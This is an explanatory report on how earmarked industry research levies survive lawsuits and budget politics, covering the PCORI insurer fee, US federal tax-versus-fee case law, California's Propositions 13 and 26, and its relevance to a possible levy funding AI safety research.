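# The legal and political durability of industry levies earmarked for research

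## What an earmarked research levy is and how one ends

An earmarked research levy is a charge that the law imposes on every firm in an industry and reserves for research. Health insurers in the United States pay one for studies that compare medical treatments, and Australian farmers pay others for crop and livestock research. "Levy" here covers any such compulsory payment, whether a court would call it a tax or a fee. A tax raises money to benefit the general public, while a fee is tied to a benefit the payer receives or a cost the payer causes.

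An earmark (British writers say "hypothecation") is the legal rule that reserves a levy's revenue for a named purpose, and it is separate from the levy itself. Bös (1999), in *Earmarked Taxation*, defined it as a rule under which the revenue (R) goes to the named purpose, whose cost is C, and R ≤ C. A government may therefore top up the research from general taxes without breaking the earmark. If R exceeds C, spending the surplus on something else is diversion. Leaving the money unspent while the research is delayed is also diversion.

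### From the insurer to the grant

The American health insurers' levy illustrates all the stages a levy can go through. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 imposed it on health insurers, and on employers that run their own health plans, to support the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI). A payer that objects can go to court, but because the law treats this federal charge as a tax, the payer must normally pay first and then sue for a refund. The payer might argue, for example, that the legislature lacked the power to impose the charge or that the money funds speech the payer rejects. If the court agrees, the later stages no longer matter.

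The next step is to set the rate, which applies to the levy base, the quantity on which the law charges the levy. Here the base is the average number of people a plan covers in a year. The IRS's *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund fee*, the US tax agency's guidance for payers, gives a rate of $3.84 a person for plan years ending between October 2025 and September 2026, so a plan with 10,000 members owes $38,400. The Treasury, rather than Congress, calculates the rate each year from projected national health spending per head (IRS, 2025). This formula leaves officials little to decide. Where an agency or industry body has more freedom to choose the rate, payers can argue that the legislature gave away its power, and a court that accepts the argument can strike down the whole charge.

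Insurers then report and pay the levy on an excise tax form due on July 31. They stop paying when the levy reaches its sunset, the date on which it ends unless the legislature renews it. The accounting firm EY, in *New amount for PCORI fee calculation increases to $3.84 per covered life* (2025), gives the original sunset as September 30, 2019. Congress let the levy lapse, then extended it 81 days later in a large spending act. The extension was retroactive, so no plan year was exempt. The present term covers plan years ending before October 1, 2029.

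The money goes into a federal trust fund, an account that records earmarked revenue and protects it less than the name suggests. A private trustee owes a duty to the beneficiaries and cannot rewrite the terms. The US government owes the beneficiaries of a federal trust fund no such duty and can change the fund's purpose by changing the law, as GAO, Congress's auditor, explained in *Federal Trust and Other Earmarked Funds* (2001). Some earmarked revenue goes into "special funds" instead, but the White House's *Trust Funds and Federal Funds* (2026) finds no substantive difference between the two and calls the choice of label arbitrary in many cases. The danger at this stage is a sweep, in which the legislature votes to move the balance elsewhere. The statute for the insurers' levy, which PolicyRisk reprints, already includes one, sending any balance left after September 30, 2029 to the general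 fund of the Treasury.

A levy can keep adding money to a federal fund, but the government cannot spend that money without an appropriation, a law that permits the spending. Under the statute reproduced in govinfo's *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund*, PCORI's fee revenue is "hereby appropriated" to the fund, which makes the appropriation permanent, with no yearly vote. The fund is still subject to sequestration, a system of automatic cuts in budget law. One spending schedule from the White House budget office, published as OpenOMB's *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund*, lists $367 million in expected fee revenue, of which $20.9 million, or 5.7 percent, is temporarily withheld. It also shows the release of $34.9 million withheld under earlier cuts.

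Even at the last step, awarding the grants, an executive that dislikes the research can stop the money by awarding nothing. PCORI's board controls most of its fund, but a fifth goes to the federal health department. *About the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund* puts the shares at 16 percent for the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) and 4 percent for the health secretary's office. Congress gave AHRQ $345 million for fiscal 2026, and the agency spent less than $15 million of it on grants, Allen (2026) reported that July in *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency Devoted to the Safety of American Healthcare*. AHRQ had issued no new grant in over a year. That October, GAO found that the administration had illegally withheld health research funds, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Illegally Withheld Lifesaving Health Research Funds* (2026). The $345 million was an ordinary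 yearly appropriation, so the episode doesn't prove that levy revenue was frozen too, but an agency that issues no grants cannot turn its share of a levy into grants either.

### Surviving a lawsuit and surviving a budget

An earmarked research levy can be legally durable without being politically durable, or the reverse. Legal durability is the ability to survive a lawsuit, and it depends mostly on how the drafter framed the charge, the rate and the body that spends the money. Political durability is the ability to survive later legislatures, budgets and administrations.

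Britain's Aggregates Levy, a charge on quarried rock, sand and gravel, has outlasted its earmark. The government introduced it in 2002 and promised part of the revenue to a Sustainability Fund, which paid for projects to reduce the local damage from quarrying. In 2010 the government abolished the fund but kept the levy, with no matching cut in the rate, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies paper *Hyping hypothecation*. The projects lost their funding, and no court was involved.

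A court can also strike down a levy that the legislature was content to keep. In 2001, the Supreme Court held that a levy on mushroom growers violated the First Amendment. Congress had left the levy in force since 1990, mainly to pay for advertising.

Legal and political durability can also conflict. Money that an industry board holds outside the Treasury is hard for a legislature to divert, but the arrangement may be easier to challenge in court because private people would be exercising public power. A drafter who guards against only one of these risks is likely to increase the other.

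### Why governments earmark

Governments earmark levies mostly because it helps get them passed. Resolve to Save Lives (2026), a public health organisation, wrote that the practical choice is often between "an earmarked health tax and no health tax at all", and pointed to the Philippines and Ghana, where governments overcame opposition by tying the tax to health spending. McCleary (1991), in *The Earmarking of Government Revenue*, a review of World Bank experience, described how an earmark can break the deadlock in which voters refuse new taxes until they know where the money will go and new spending until they know who will pay.

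James Buchanan developed an economic theory of earmarking in his 1963 article "The Economics of Earmarked Taxes", reprinted in *Debt and Taxes* (2000). In his model of general funding, a budget authority first fixes the share of the budget that each of two public goods receives, and the median voter (the one whose vote decides the outcome) then chooses only the total. Suppose that voter wants 60 for roads and 20 for research, and the authority splits every budget in half. A budget of 80 gives each good 40, which is too little for roads and too much for research, and no other total gets both right. With a separate tax for each good, the voter can choose 60 and 20. Buchanan's result depends on dropping the assumption, traditional in public finance, that a single planner makes every decision. For such a planner, an earmark is only one more constraint.

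McCleary noted that general funding and earmarking produce the same result if the same voter would be decisive on both the mix and the size of the budget. Bös objected that whoever organises the vote on an earmarked tax will have interests of their own. In a parliamentary system, one ministry usually taxes and another spends, and each knows things that parliament does not. When Bös modelled that arrangement, earmarking was optimal less often than in the traditional analysis, which assumes a fully informed planner. Politicians who wanted votes chose earmarking more readily than those who wanted to maximise welfare, and paid inefficiently high costs for it.

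Buchanan's efficiency argument assumes that the voters who pay a tax also enjoy what it funds, as drivers do when fuel tax pays for roads. Research levies don't fit this assumption, because the firms that pay them are a small part of the electorate and much of the benefit of the research goes to other people. The levy rate therefore doesn't show how much research the public would be willing to buy. Such a levy can still be defended on the ground that the industry causes the harm under study, but that argument is about fairness rather than efficiency.

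Another defence of earmarking is that it constrains the next government. Brett and Keen (2000), in *Political uncertainty and the earmarking of environmental taxes*, modelled a green government that expects a less green successor. If revenue from a pollution tax goes into the general budget, the successor may spend it in ways the current government considers wasteful. Earmarking is inefficient, but the government will accept that loss if protecting the revenue is worth more. The politicians most likely to earmark are green ones in a weak position. Earmarking lets them set the tax higher than they otherwise would, though still below the Pigovian level, at which the tax equals the harm that the pollution does to others. Marsiliani and Renström (2000), in *Time Inconsistency in Environmental Policy*, reached a related result with a two-period model in which an elected decision-maker has reason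 to abandon in the second period the policy that looked best in the first. Earmarking rules achieve only part of what a binding commitment would.

All of this assumes that the earmark binds, but a successor government with a majority can repeal it. An earmark constrains that government only to the extent that repeal would lose it votes or provoke a fight with the people who receive the money. The political scientist Eric Patashnik examined what creates these deterrents in his work on federal trust funds. In McCleary's cases, governments frequently withheld the earmarked money or suspended the arrangement. If Brett and Keen are right about who earmarks, many of these funds will be set up by a government that expects to lose power and inherited by one that would rather use the money for something else.

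### Why finance ministries object

Finance ministries dislike earmarks on principle. The King's Fund's *Hypothecated funding for health and care* (2018) described opposition to full hypothecation as long-standing orthodoxy at the UK Treasury. A Treasury minister told Parliament that governments in general decide spending by need, not by the source of the revenue (Hansard, 1998). The OECD recommends that its members keep earmarking "to a minimum", but Immervoll (2024), in *Financing Social Protection in OECD Countries*, found that most of them earmark revenue.

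Critics of earmarking worry first that earmarked money is not available when a war or a recession makes another purpose more urgent, and that the programme receiving it has less reason to spend it well. McCleary replied that general budgets are not very flexible either, because debt interest, social insurance and existing programmes take most of the money before anyone makes a choice. That is a fair point, but it gives little reason to earmark more.

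The mismatch between revenue and need is harder to answer. There is no reason to expect a levy to raise the amount its purpose requires. The insurers' levy rose from $3.47 to $3.84 a person in one year, or about 11 percent, because projected health spending rose, not because research needs had grown by that much. Excess revenue can also end an earmark. Bös described the German "waterpenny", a state tax on water users that was meant to compensate farmers for environmental restrictions. When it became clear that the tax raised more than the compensation required, the state dropped the earmark.

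In *New policies create a new politics*, Ergas argued in 2008 against an Australian plan to fund clean-energy research from the sale of carbon permits. If such research is more likely to succeed, he argued, the government should spend more on it now, but today's carbon price should be lower, so the permits would raise less money just when the case for research was strongest. He added that trained scientists are scarce even in the medium term, so a sudden increase in funding for one field may mostly raise their pay and draw them out of other fields. That seems right for any young field, and it is a reason to let a levy grow slowly. His evidence that earmarked research is of lower quality is weaker, because it comes from studies of American "congressional earmarks", in which legislators steer grants to favoured projects. A levy whose board awards grants by open competition need not have that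 problem.

A ministry can also object that the earmark does nothing. Another IFS paper distinguishes strong earmarking, where revenue determines spending, from weak earmarking, which is purely formal. Under weak earmarking, a government can credit the levy to research and cut general research funding by the same amount, which economists call supplanting. In *Dedicating Tax Revenue*, a study of US earmarks, Crowley and Hoffer found the earmarks ineffective at raising total spending on the named purpose. The same levy cannot be too rigid and also have no effect on spending, and which objection applies depends a good deal on how the levy is drafted.

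### Why the question arises for AI

Frontier AI developers fund safety research voluntarily and can cut that funding at will. Interest in taxing the industry has grown. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) set out options for local, state and federal government, from a water fee on data centres to a tax on AI companies' revenue, and marked those that policymakers had already proposed or enacted. None of its 34 headings is a levy for safety research, so anyone drafting one has to work from the record of levies in other industries.

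## Choosing between a tax and a fee under US federal law

Anyone drafting a research levy for Congress has to decide early whether to write it as a tax or a fee. The choice affects who may impose the charge and how payers can challenge it. For some purposes, though, courts disregard the statute's label and look at what the charge does.

### What the payer gets for the money

The leading case is *National Cable Television Association v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1974. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wanted the industries it regulated to cover its costs, so it charged cable television systems 30 cents a year for each subscriber. It relied on the Independent Offices Appropriations Act, which lets federal agencies charge for "a service or thing of value" that they provide. Under the Act's text, reproduced in *William Thomas, et al. v. Network Solutions, Inc*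 (Randolph, 1999), each charge must be fair and based on the government's costs, the value to the recipient, the "public policy or interest served" and other relevant facts.

The Supreme Court read those words narrowly, although taken literally they would let an agency charge almost anything. Justice Douglas wrote that a legislature may tax people solely on their ability to pay, regardless of what they get in return. A fee is charged for a voluntary act, such as applying for a licence to run a broadcast station, and the applicant receives a benefit that other members of society do not share. An agency that set its charges by reference to public policy would in effect be taxing, and Douglas would not assume that Congress had delegated that power in a few general words. The proper measure of a fee was the value to the recipient. Regulation benefited both cable operators and the public, and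 the FCC could not charge the operators for the public's share.

A companion case from the same day, Federal Power Commission v. New England Power, poses a bigger problem for research levies. The commission had charged every utility under its jurisdiction an annual sum in proportion to the utility's sales, whether or not the utility had asked for anything. The Court held that an agency may charge an identifiable company for a specific service but may not charge a whole industry for being regulated. It relied on the government's budget guidance, under which agencies should not charge for a service when the final beneficiary is hard to identify and the service mainly helps the general public.

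Most research benefits people who didn't pay for it, which makes a charge to fund it look more like a tax than a fee. When a public institute publishes a study comparing two treatments, the insurers that paid for it can read it, and so can every doctor, patient and rival. A drafter could move the charge closer to a fee by giving only the payers access to the results, but that would remove most of the public's reason for having the research. An agency can more easily charge a fee for testing one firm's product at that firm's request. Later decisions of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, let an agency recover the full cost of such a service even when the public also benefits. It is harder to bill any particular firm for the general research that produced the test method.

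Under the 1974 test, only the benefit to the payer counts, so a federal levy that pays for open research is very likely to be a tax. Arguing that the industry causes the harm under study doesn't help make the levy a fee, although some state courts give that argument legal weight.

### Four rules that depend on the answer

An agency with no levy statute of its own can rely only on the Independent Offices Appropriations Act, which since 1974 has covered fees but not taxes. A separate statute requires officials who receive money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury, as Randolph noted, so the agency could not keep even a valid fee for research unless another law allowed it. A research levy therefore needs Congress both to authorise the charge and to reserve the money for research.

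The Origination Clause of the Constitution requires "all Bills for raising Revenue" to start in the House of Representatives. In United States v. Munoz-Flores (1990), a man convicted of two federal misdemeanours owed a special assessment of $25 on each, which went to a fund for crime victims. He challenged the assessment on the ground that it had started in the Senate. The Supreme Court held that the origin did not matter, because the clause covers laws that raise money for the government generally, not a law that creates a particular programme and raises money to support it. Any money above the fund's cap went to the Treasury, but the Court treated that possible surplus as incidental.

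A levy earmarked for a named research programme therefore probably falls outside the Origination Clause, even if it is a tax for other purposes. But the Court observed in a footnote that some of the cost of helping victims can fairly be attributed to people convicted of crimes, and that a programme with no connection to its payers might be a different case. So the argument that the industry causes the harm has some value here, though it is useless under the 1974 test. A drafter can avoid the dispute by starting the bill in the House, or by having the Senate amend a House bill. The Affordable Care Act, which created the insurers' research levy, began as a House bill on tax credits for service members buying homes, and the Senate replaced the entire text.

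The Export Clause is stricter, forbidding any federal "Tax or Duty" on articles exported from a state, whatever procedure Congress follows. The Harbor Maintenance Tax, which dates from 1986, charged shippers 0.125 percent of the value of their cargo and put the money into a trust fund for harbour work. In United States v. United States Shoe Corp. (1998), an exporter sought a refund. The government defended the charge as a user fee because the fund paid to maintain the harbours that shippers used.

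The Court unanimously disagreed. A user fee has to match the services that the payer uses or could use, and the value of cargo is a poor measure of that. At the statutory rate, a shipper owed $1,250 on $1 million of microchips and $62.50 on $50,000 of gravel, though the gravel may well need a bigger ship and a deeper channel. Reserving the revenue for harbours did not turn the tax into a fee. The same reasoning would apply more strongly to a research levy charged on sales, because research is even less closely connected to any one shipment than dredging is.

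The government stopped collecting the harbour tax on exports but kept collecting it on imports and domestic cargo. The Export Clause is therefore likely to remove part of a research levy's base rather than invalidate the whole levy. A tax on a firm's overall net income can also include its profits from exporting, as the Court held in 1918. It is much less clear how the clause applies to a service sold online to customers abroad, since it was written for "articles".

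The fourth rule is about lawsuits, and it favors the government if the levy is a tax. The Anti-Injunction Act bars suits whose purpose is to stop the assessment or collection of a federal tax, so health insurers must pay their research levy before they can contest it. A payer files a refund claim with the IRS, normally within three years of filing the return or two years of paying, and can sue once the IRS refuses the claim or six months pass without a decision. If a levy is charged on separate units or transactions, courts often let the payer challenge it by paying on just one and suing for that amount. Even so, the money keeps coming in while the case proceeds. Payers of an ordinary regulatory fee can ask a court to block it before anyone pays.

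### When Congress's own label counts

In National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius (2012), the Supreme Court held that the same charge was not a tax under the Anti-Injunction Act but was a tax under the Constitution. The Affordable Care Act required most people to buy health insurance or make a payment. The Court held that the Anti-Injunction Act did not bar the lawsuit, because Congress had called the payment a "penalty" and had used "tax" for other charges in the same law. It then upheld the payment as an exercise of Congress's power to tax.

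The label Congress chooses matters under the Anti-Injunction Act because Congress can decide what an ordinary statute covers, and its wording is good evidence of what it decided. The Constitution, however, limits Congress, which could escape those limits if renaming a payment were enough. On the constitutional question, the Court therefore looked at how the payment worked. People paid it to the IRS with their income tax returns, it raised revenue, it usually cost less than insurance, and going without insurance broke no other law.

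The Court took the same approach in the harbour case, where the levy was labelled a "tax" and the government asked the Court to look past the label. A drafter can therefore control whether the Anti-Injunction Act applies by choosing the right words, but wording alone will not keep a levy from violating the Export Clause.

### A research levy with no statute behind it

The closest federal precedent for a research levy that an agency created on its own comes from the early commercial internet. In 1992, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American basic science, chose a private company, Network Solutions, to register domain names, including those ending in ".com". NSF paid the company's costs plus a fixed fee. When NSF asked for bids, only 3,950 non-military names existed, and about 229 were being added each month. Randolph recounted that by September 1997, 125,000 were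 being added each month.

NSF could not sensibly keep paying for that. According to the government's later Supreme Court brief in *Thomas v. Network Solutions, Inc.*, by Waxman, Ogden and colleagues, a panel of 16 outside reviewers recommended that the company charge its customers. From September 14, 1995, a new registration cost $100 for two years, and renewal cost $50 a year. The company kept 70 percent as payment for its services. The other 30 percent ($30 of each new registration and $15 of each renewal) went into an account for preserving and enhancing the internet's "Intellectual Infrastructure". No statute mentioned this charge, which NSF and the company had agreed to impose on customers.

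Registrants sued in October 1997. Their complaint was strong under the 1974 test because only 70 percent of what they paid was for their domain names, and the other 30 percent was for improvements that every internet user would share. In February 1998 the district court froze the account, and on April 6 it held that the 30 percent was a tax, which NSF could not impose without authority from Congress. It postponed a decision on refunds.

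Congress acted within weeks, through section 8003 of a supplemental spending act. The section identified the lawsuit by name and number and declared the 30 percent "legalized and ratified and confirmed", as if an earlier act had authorised it. The district court then dismissed the case. The D.C. Circuit affirmed in May 1999, relying on United States v. Heinszen (1907). Under that decision, Congress may ratify an official action that it could have authorised originally, provided that nobody has since acquired rights that ratification would upset.

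The registrants had two main replies. The first was that section 8003 ratified a "fee", so it could not have validated a tax. Randolph answered that the district court had not held any fee illegal, so on that reading Congress had ratified nothing. The second was that Congress could never have given NSF open-ended power to tax the internet. But section 8003 gave NSF no discretion. Congress already knew the amount, dates and purpose of the charge when it approved it. As Waxman and colleagues argued, limits on delegation do not apply where Congress itself acts.

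The ratification therefore supplied the missing authority only for the 30 percent that Network Solutions collected between September 14, 1995 and March 31, 1998. It did not authorize further collection, and NSF had already ended the assessment for registrations from April 1. It also did not cover the company's 70 percent, which registrants challenged separately as exceeding the cost of the service. The D.C. Circuit rejected that claim because the Independent Offices Appropriations Act covers services an agency provides. A private company had registered the names, no law required NSF to register them, and the company owed none of its 70 percent to the Treasury.

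Only the district court held that the 30 percent surcharge was a tax. The appeals court assumed so for the sake of argument, since the ratification would settle the matter either way. No party had raised the point, so Randolph also assumed that Congress can ratify a charge even after a court has ruled against it. The government could cite good authority for this. As Waxman and colleagues pointed out, the Supreme Court had already declared the import duties in Heinszen unlawful when Congress ratified them. But the registrants had no final judgment in 1998, and payers who had already won a final order for refunds would be much harder to defeat.

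The rescue also changed who would control the money. Under the 1995 agreement, Network Solutions was supposed to find ways for "the Internet communities" to help decide how to spend the fund. Congress had already told NSF to take $23 million of it for the Next Generation Internet programme, but NSF had spent none of that when the court froze the account. Under Section 8003, the remaining money went to the Treasury, for NSF to spend on networking. The payers lost their refund, and the internet communities no longer had a say in the spending, but the money stayed roughly within the field for which NSF had raised it.

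### Tariffs and the $100,000 visa payment

The domain-name surcharge was small enough that Congress could settle its legal status in a spending bill. In 2025 President Trump imposed far larger charges without new legislation, and the resulting cases have made it harder for any part of the executive branch to rely on general statutory language to impose a levy.

President Trump imposed tariffs of 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods, and of at least 10 percent on goods from all trading partners, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. This 1977 law lets a president respond to foreign threats by regulating imports, among other steps. In February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, that the Act does not authorise tariffs.

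The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and a tariff is a tax because it raises revenue. As the government conceded, the president has no inherent peacetime power to impose one, so he needed a statute. The Act lists nine verbs, from "investigate" to "prohibit", and does not mention tariffs or duties. The majority did not read "regulate" to include a power to tax. The government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax, and it accepted that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate the trading of securities but not tax it. The Act also covers exports, so reading "regulate" to include taxation would have made the Act partly unconstitutional under the Export Clause.

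Chief Justice Roberts also argued that Congress must speak clearly before courts will find an extraordinary power in a statute, especially where the power of the purse is at stake. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that broader argument. Justice Kagan and two colleagues thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to reach the same result. All six agreed on the narrower point, which is the one that matters for a research levy. Under it, an agency whose statute only lets it regulate an industry cannot tax that industry to pay for research.

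The U.S. Supreme Court called raising revenue "the defining feature of a tax" when it was distinguishing taxes from regulation. Fees raise revenue too, so the Court's 1974 test is still needed to distinguish taxes from fees.

The visa payment raised the issue in a form closer to an industry levy. An H-1B visa lets an American employer hire a foreign worker in a specialised occupation for up to six years. Government charges for a petition had ranged from $960 to $7,595. A September 2025 proclamation added $100,000 for new petitions, and the administration later limited the payment mainly to petitions for workers outside the country. The administration relied on a statute that lets the president impose "any restrictions he may deem to be appropriate" on the entry of foreigners.

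A district judge in Washington upheld the payment that December as a valid restriction on entry. In June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts disagreed, in a case brought by twenty states. Sorokin (2026), in *State of California et al. v. Markwayne Mullin et al*, held that the payment was a tax. It was not a penalty, because hiring an H-1B worker is lawful. The government argued that the payment could hardly be meant to raise revenue, because it had reduced the total collected from H-1B petitions. Sorokin replied that a flat 4 percent income tax would also raise less than the present system and would still be a tax. The government instead called the charge "a regulatory payment", but it neither defined the term nor cited any authority for it. Sorokin concluded that the president had no power to impose the charge, because the word "restrictions", like "regulate", does not include taxation.

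The government appealed, arguing that the payment is not a tax and that the president could order it even if it were, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Says Trump H-1B Fee Isn’t a Tax, Should Continue on Appeal* (2026). It also asked the First Circuit, the appeals court in Boston, to suspend Sorokin's ruling during the appeal. The court refused in July in *State of California v. Markwayne Mullin* (2026), deciding only that the government had not made a strong showing that it would win. Its reasoning did not depend on calling the payment a tax. Under *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989), Congress must clearly authorise a charge for administrative costs that do not directly benefit the payers, whether the charge is called a fee or a tax. Calling a charge a fee therefore does little to help an agency if a court finds that the payers do not benefit directly.

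The First Circuit also pointed to the explicit language Congress uses when it wants employers to pay. Existing law requires officials to "impose a fee" on H-1B petitions and divides the money among named uses, including science and technology education. This small earmarked levy has the express authority that the $100,000 payment lacked.

The litigation was still unfinished in late November 2026. In March, judges in Washington heard an appeal against the December ruling, and two of them seemed uneasy with the claim that courts could not review the payment at all, according to Law360's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of Ameri v. DHS*. The immigration agency agreed in July to stop collecting the payment, according to *Federal Court Cases*, a tracker kept by AILA, the immigration lawyers' association. The president nevertheless extended the proclamation for a year in September. Twelve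 days later, a California judge blocked the agencies from enforcing it because they had skipped public notice and comment and had not considered alternatives. The judge did not decide whether the payment was a tax, according to the Justice Action Center, which represents plaintiffs in that case.

In August the administration proposed charging $103,265 for H-1B petitions that count towards the annual cap, relying on a law that lets the immigration service recover the full cost of its work. According to *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the theory is that the fee would also cover immigration work at other departments, including Labor, Justice and State. The law allows some subsidy between payers, since the costs it covers expressly include serving asylum applicants free of charge. It is doubtful that the law permits a six-figure charge, and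 AIP expects lawsuits. A research agency that wanted to use its licence fees to fund general research would need much the same argument, probably without anything like the asylum clause to support it.

### What a drafter gains and loses with a tax

When Congress enacts the levy itself, a tax is usually safer than a fee. A tax does not require proof that the research benefits the firms that pay for it. Its rate can also depend on a firm's revenue or size, whereas that kind of rate kept the harbour charge from qualifying as a user fee. If the levy comes under the Anti-Injunction Act, a firm that opposes it cannot sue to block collection before the first grant is made.

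A drafter who chooses a tax gives up the chance of acting without Congress, though that chance was always of little use for research. The tax probably has to exempt exports. In the House, it goes to the Ways and Means Committee, whose members may care less about the research than members of the science or commerce committees do. Many legislators who would vote for a "fee" would not vote for a "tax". A refund system delays a legal defeat but does not prevent it. If payers win after several years, the government may have to refund several years of revenue that researchers have already spent.

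The levy on health insurers avoids part of this trade-off. Congress called the charge a fee throughout the statute but placed it in the Internal Revenue Code and directed that, for purposes of tax procedure, the fees "shall be treated as if they were taxes". That procedure includes the Anti-Injunction Act, which therefore protects the levy despite its name. The payment for going without insurance, also created by the Affordable Care Act, had no equivalent provision, and its opponents sued on the day the president signed the law, almost four years before anyone could owe the money.

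## Levying at state level

Congress passes taxes and fees by the same vote, but some states make taxes harder to pass. California requires two-thirds of each house for a tax and usually only a simple majority for a fee. Colorado requires voter approval for new taxes. In these states, whether a levy is classified as a tax or a fee can determine whether it becomes law. California's rules matter especially for an AI levy because several leading developers have their headquarters there.

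### Charging an industry for the harm it causes

The two-thirds rule comes from Proposition 13, which California voters approved in 1978. The proposition did not define "tax", as Legal Planet noted in *California Supreme Court Ruling Represents Big Win for State Water* (2018), so the courts had to. Their leading case concerned a 1991 law that charged companies responsible for lead contamination to fund screening and follow-up care for children. The state health department based each company's charge on its responsibility for the contamination or its market share. A company that could show its products left no lasting contamination owed nothing.

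The legislature had passed the law by a simple majority. Sinclair Paint paid $97,825.26 for 1991 and sued for a refund. It argued that the charge was a tax because the money helped children rather than paint companies and the law required nothing of the companies except payment. That argument would probably have succeeded under the federal test of 1974, and it persuaded two lower courts.

In *Sinclair Paint Co. v. State Bd. of Equalization* (1997), the California Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument that the state's lead-poisoning levy was on its face a tax. It held that a state may impose a regulatory fee to make a business pay for the harm it causes, even if the business gets nothing in return. The total must not exceed the reasonable cost of the programme, and each payer's share must bear a reasonable relationship to the burden it creates. The court also relied on the law's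 requirement of a causal link between product and harm and its ban on spending the money for general purposes. It sent the case back to let Sinclair try to prove that its fee failed these tests.

The ruling gave some support to research levies. The court observed that a large fee may push companies to develop safer products, but this would be the companies' own research rather than public research funded by the fee. A closer example is the state's fee on oil manufacturers, which paid for recycling and "research and demonstration projects", according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Overview of Proposition 26* (2010).

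AI safety research fits the lead-paint reasoning less well, because much of it concerns harms that have not happened yet. The California Supreme Court allowed fees for "anticipated" harm, but a state would still need a basis for dividing the fee among developers, and nobody has measured how much each one contributes to a future accident. Courts may not demand much precision. Shell sought a refund of $3.9 million it had paid for 2002 under the same lead law and lost (*Equilon Enterprises v. St. Bd. of Equalization*, California Court of Appeal). According to the state tax agency's *Business Taxes Law Guide* (CDTFA, 2026), the resulting rule is that the record needs to show a reasonable basis for the allocation.

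### What Proposition 26 left open

Business groups tried to overturn the lead-paint ruling at the ballot box. The state Chamber of Commerce was among the sponsors of Proposition 37, according to the California Budget Center's *Taxes vs. Fees* (2000). Voters rejected that measure but approved Proposition 26 ten years later. The amended *California Constitution* defines a tax as "any levy, charge, or exaction of any kind imposed by the State", with five exceptions. The state now has to prove that a charge is not a tax, whereas Sinclair Paint had to prove that its fee was invalid.

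Two of the exceptions cover charges for a benefit or service that the state provides directly to the payer. The state may not provide it to anyone who has not paid, and the charge may not exceed the reasonable cost. Like a federal fee, such a charge could fund testing a developer's model but not open research.

Another exception covers the reasonable cost of issuing licences and carrying out investigations, inspections and audits. New York's RAISE Act assessment, which charges large AI developers for their own oversight, resembles this kind of fee. The exception is probably the best available way to fund a limited research programme. If inspectors need a new test for dangerous capabilities, the state could argue that developing it is part of the cost of inspection. That argument weakens as the research becomes less useful to inspectors. The exception also covers enforcing agricultural marketing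 orders, which gives farm levies some protection that an AI levy lacks.

The remaining exceptions cover the use of state property and penalties for breaking the law. California could rent out a state-owned computing cluster and spend the income on research, but developers with their own computers would not have to rent it. Penalties would raise money only when somebody broke the law.

None of the five covers a fee simply because the payer's industry causes harm. Legal Planet's *My vote for the most important ballot initiative for California's environment* (2010) quotes the Legislative Analyst, who expected most of the newly reclassified charges to address "health, environmental, or other societal or economic concerns". A new levy for open safety research would very likely need a two-thirds vote.

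Proposition 26 left older fees in place, and the lead fee still appears in the 2026 tax guide. But extending a fee past its sunset date can require a two-thirds vote, even if the original needed only a simple majority, because the extension can count as a tax. California's Seismic Safety Commission, with a budget of about $1.3 million a year, depended on a fee on insurers that expired in July 2012. When Governor Jerry Brown proposed extending it, the Legislative Analyst concluded that the extension would be a tax, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 26 (2010)*.

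Industry support doesn't necessarily secure a two-thirds vote. Paint manufacturers supported a 2010 law that charged them for the collection of leftover paint, but its author, the legislator Jared Huffman, told the Los Angeles Times (2010) that there was little hope of a two-thirds majority if the legislature had to vote again. Supporters of a tax can go to the voters instead, since a statewide initiative needs only a simple majority. The tobacco tax that funds California's tobacco research account passed this way.

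Supporters who still want a fee should document the costs it would cover before they enact it. The California State Treasurer's *What Is a Tax?* gives this advice to local governments, which carry the same burden of proof as the state, and suggests commissioning an independent study. A study for a research fee would have to justify the size of the programme as well as each payer's share.

### The electricity surcharge that avoided the two-thirds vote

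California has upheld one research levy since Proposition 26, a replacement for one that the legislature had failed to renew. A 1996 law made the three big private electric utilities collect a surcharge from their customers, partly for energy research. The surcharge was due to end on January 1, 2012, and its supporters could not win the two-thirds vote needed to extend it. Governor Brown then asked the Public Utilities Commission (PUC), which regulates the utilities, to keep such programmes going under its own powers. The PUC created the Electric Program Investment Charge (EPIC), a surcharge of $162 million a year for renewable energy research and demonstration projects.

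Southern California Edison, one of the three utilities, challenged EPIC. It argued that the PUC could set rates for the utilities' own operations but could not raise money for another state agency to give to outside researchers. It added that the legislature's failure to renew the old surcharge had ended the policy behind it. Edison also argued that EPIC was a tax, which only the legislature could impose, and that the PUC had given away its authority over the money.

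In *Southern California Edison Co. v. Public Utilities Commission* (2014), the California Court of Appeal rejected every argument the utility made. The PUC draws its powers from the state constitution and may do anything closely related to regulating utilities unless a statute forbids it. The legislature's failure to pass a bill does not count as a prohibition. In 2008 the legislature had expressly barred the commission from funding a climate research institute, which showed that it knew how to stop the PUC. It instead created a fund for the EPIC money and later capped collections at the level the PUC had chosen.

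On the tax question, the court reasoned first that Proposition 26 requires a two-thirds vote for a "change in state statute" that raises anyone's taxes, and a PUC decision is not a statute. It also classified EPIC as a regulatory fee. The charge equaled the old surcharge minus its energy-efficiency component, and the research had to make electricity cheaper, safer or more reliable for the customers who paid. Any benefit to others was incidental, and the PUC had arranged the payments so that the state could not divert them to general spending.

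The argument about statutes is the stronger of the two, but it does not help a legislature that wants to write its own levy. The fee argument seems vulnerable because the amount of the old surcharge shows what California used to spend, not what the new research would reasonably cost. The court also quoted the exception for benefits "not provided to those not charged", but energy research can benefit people who never paid the surcharge, and calling those benefits incidental does not fully resolve the problem.

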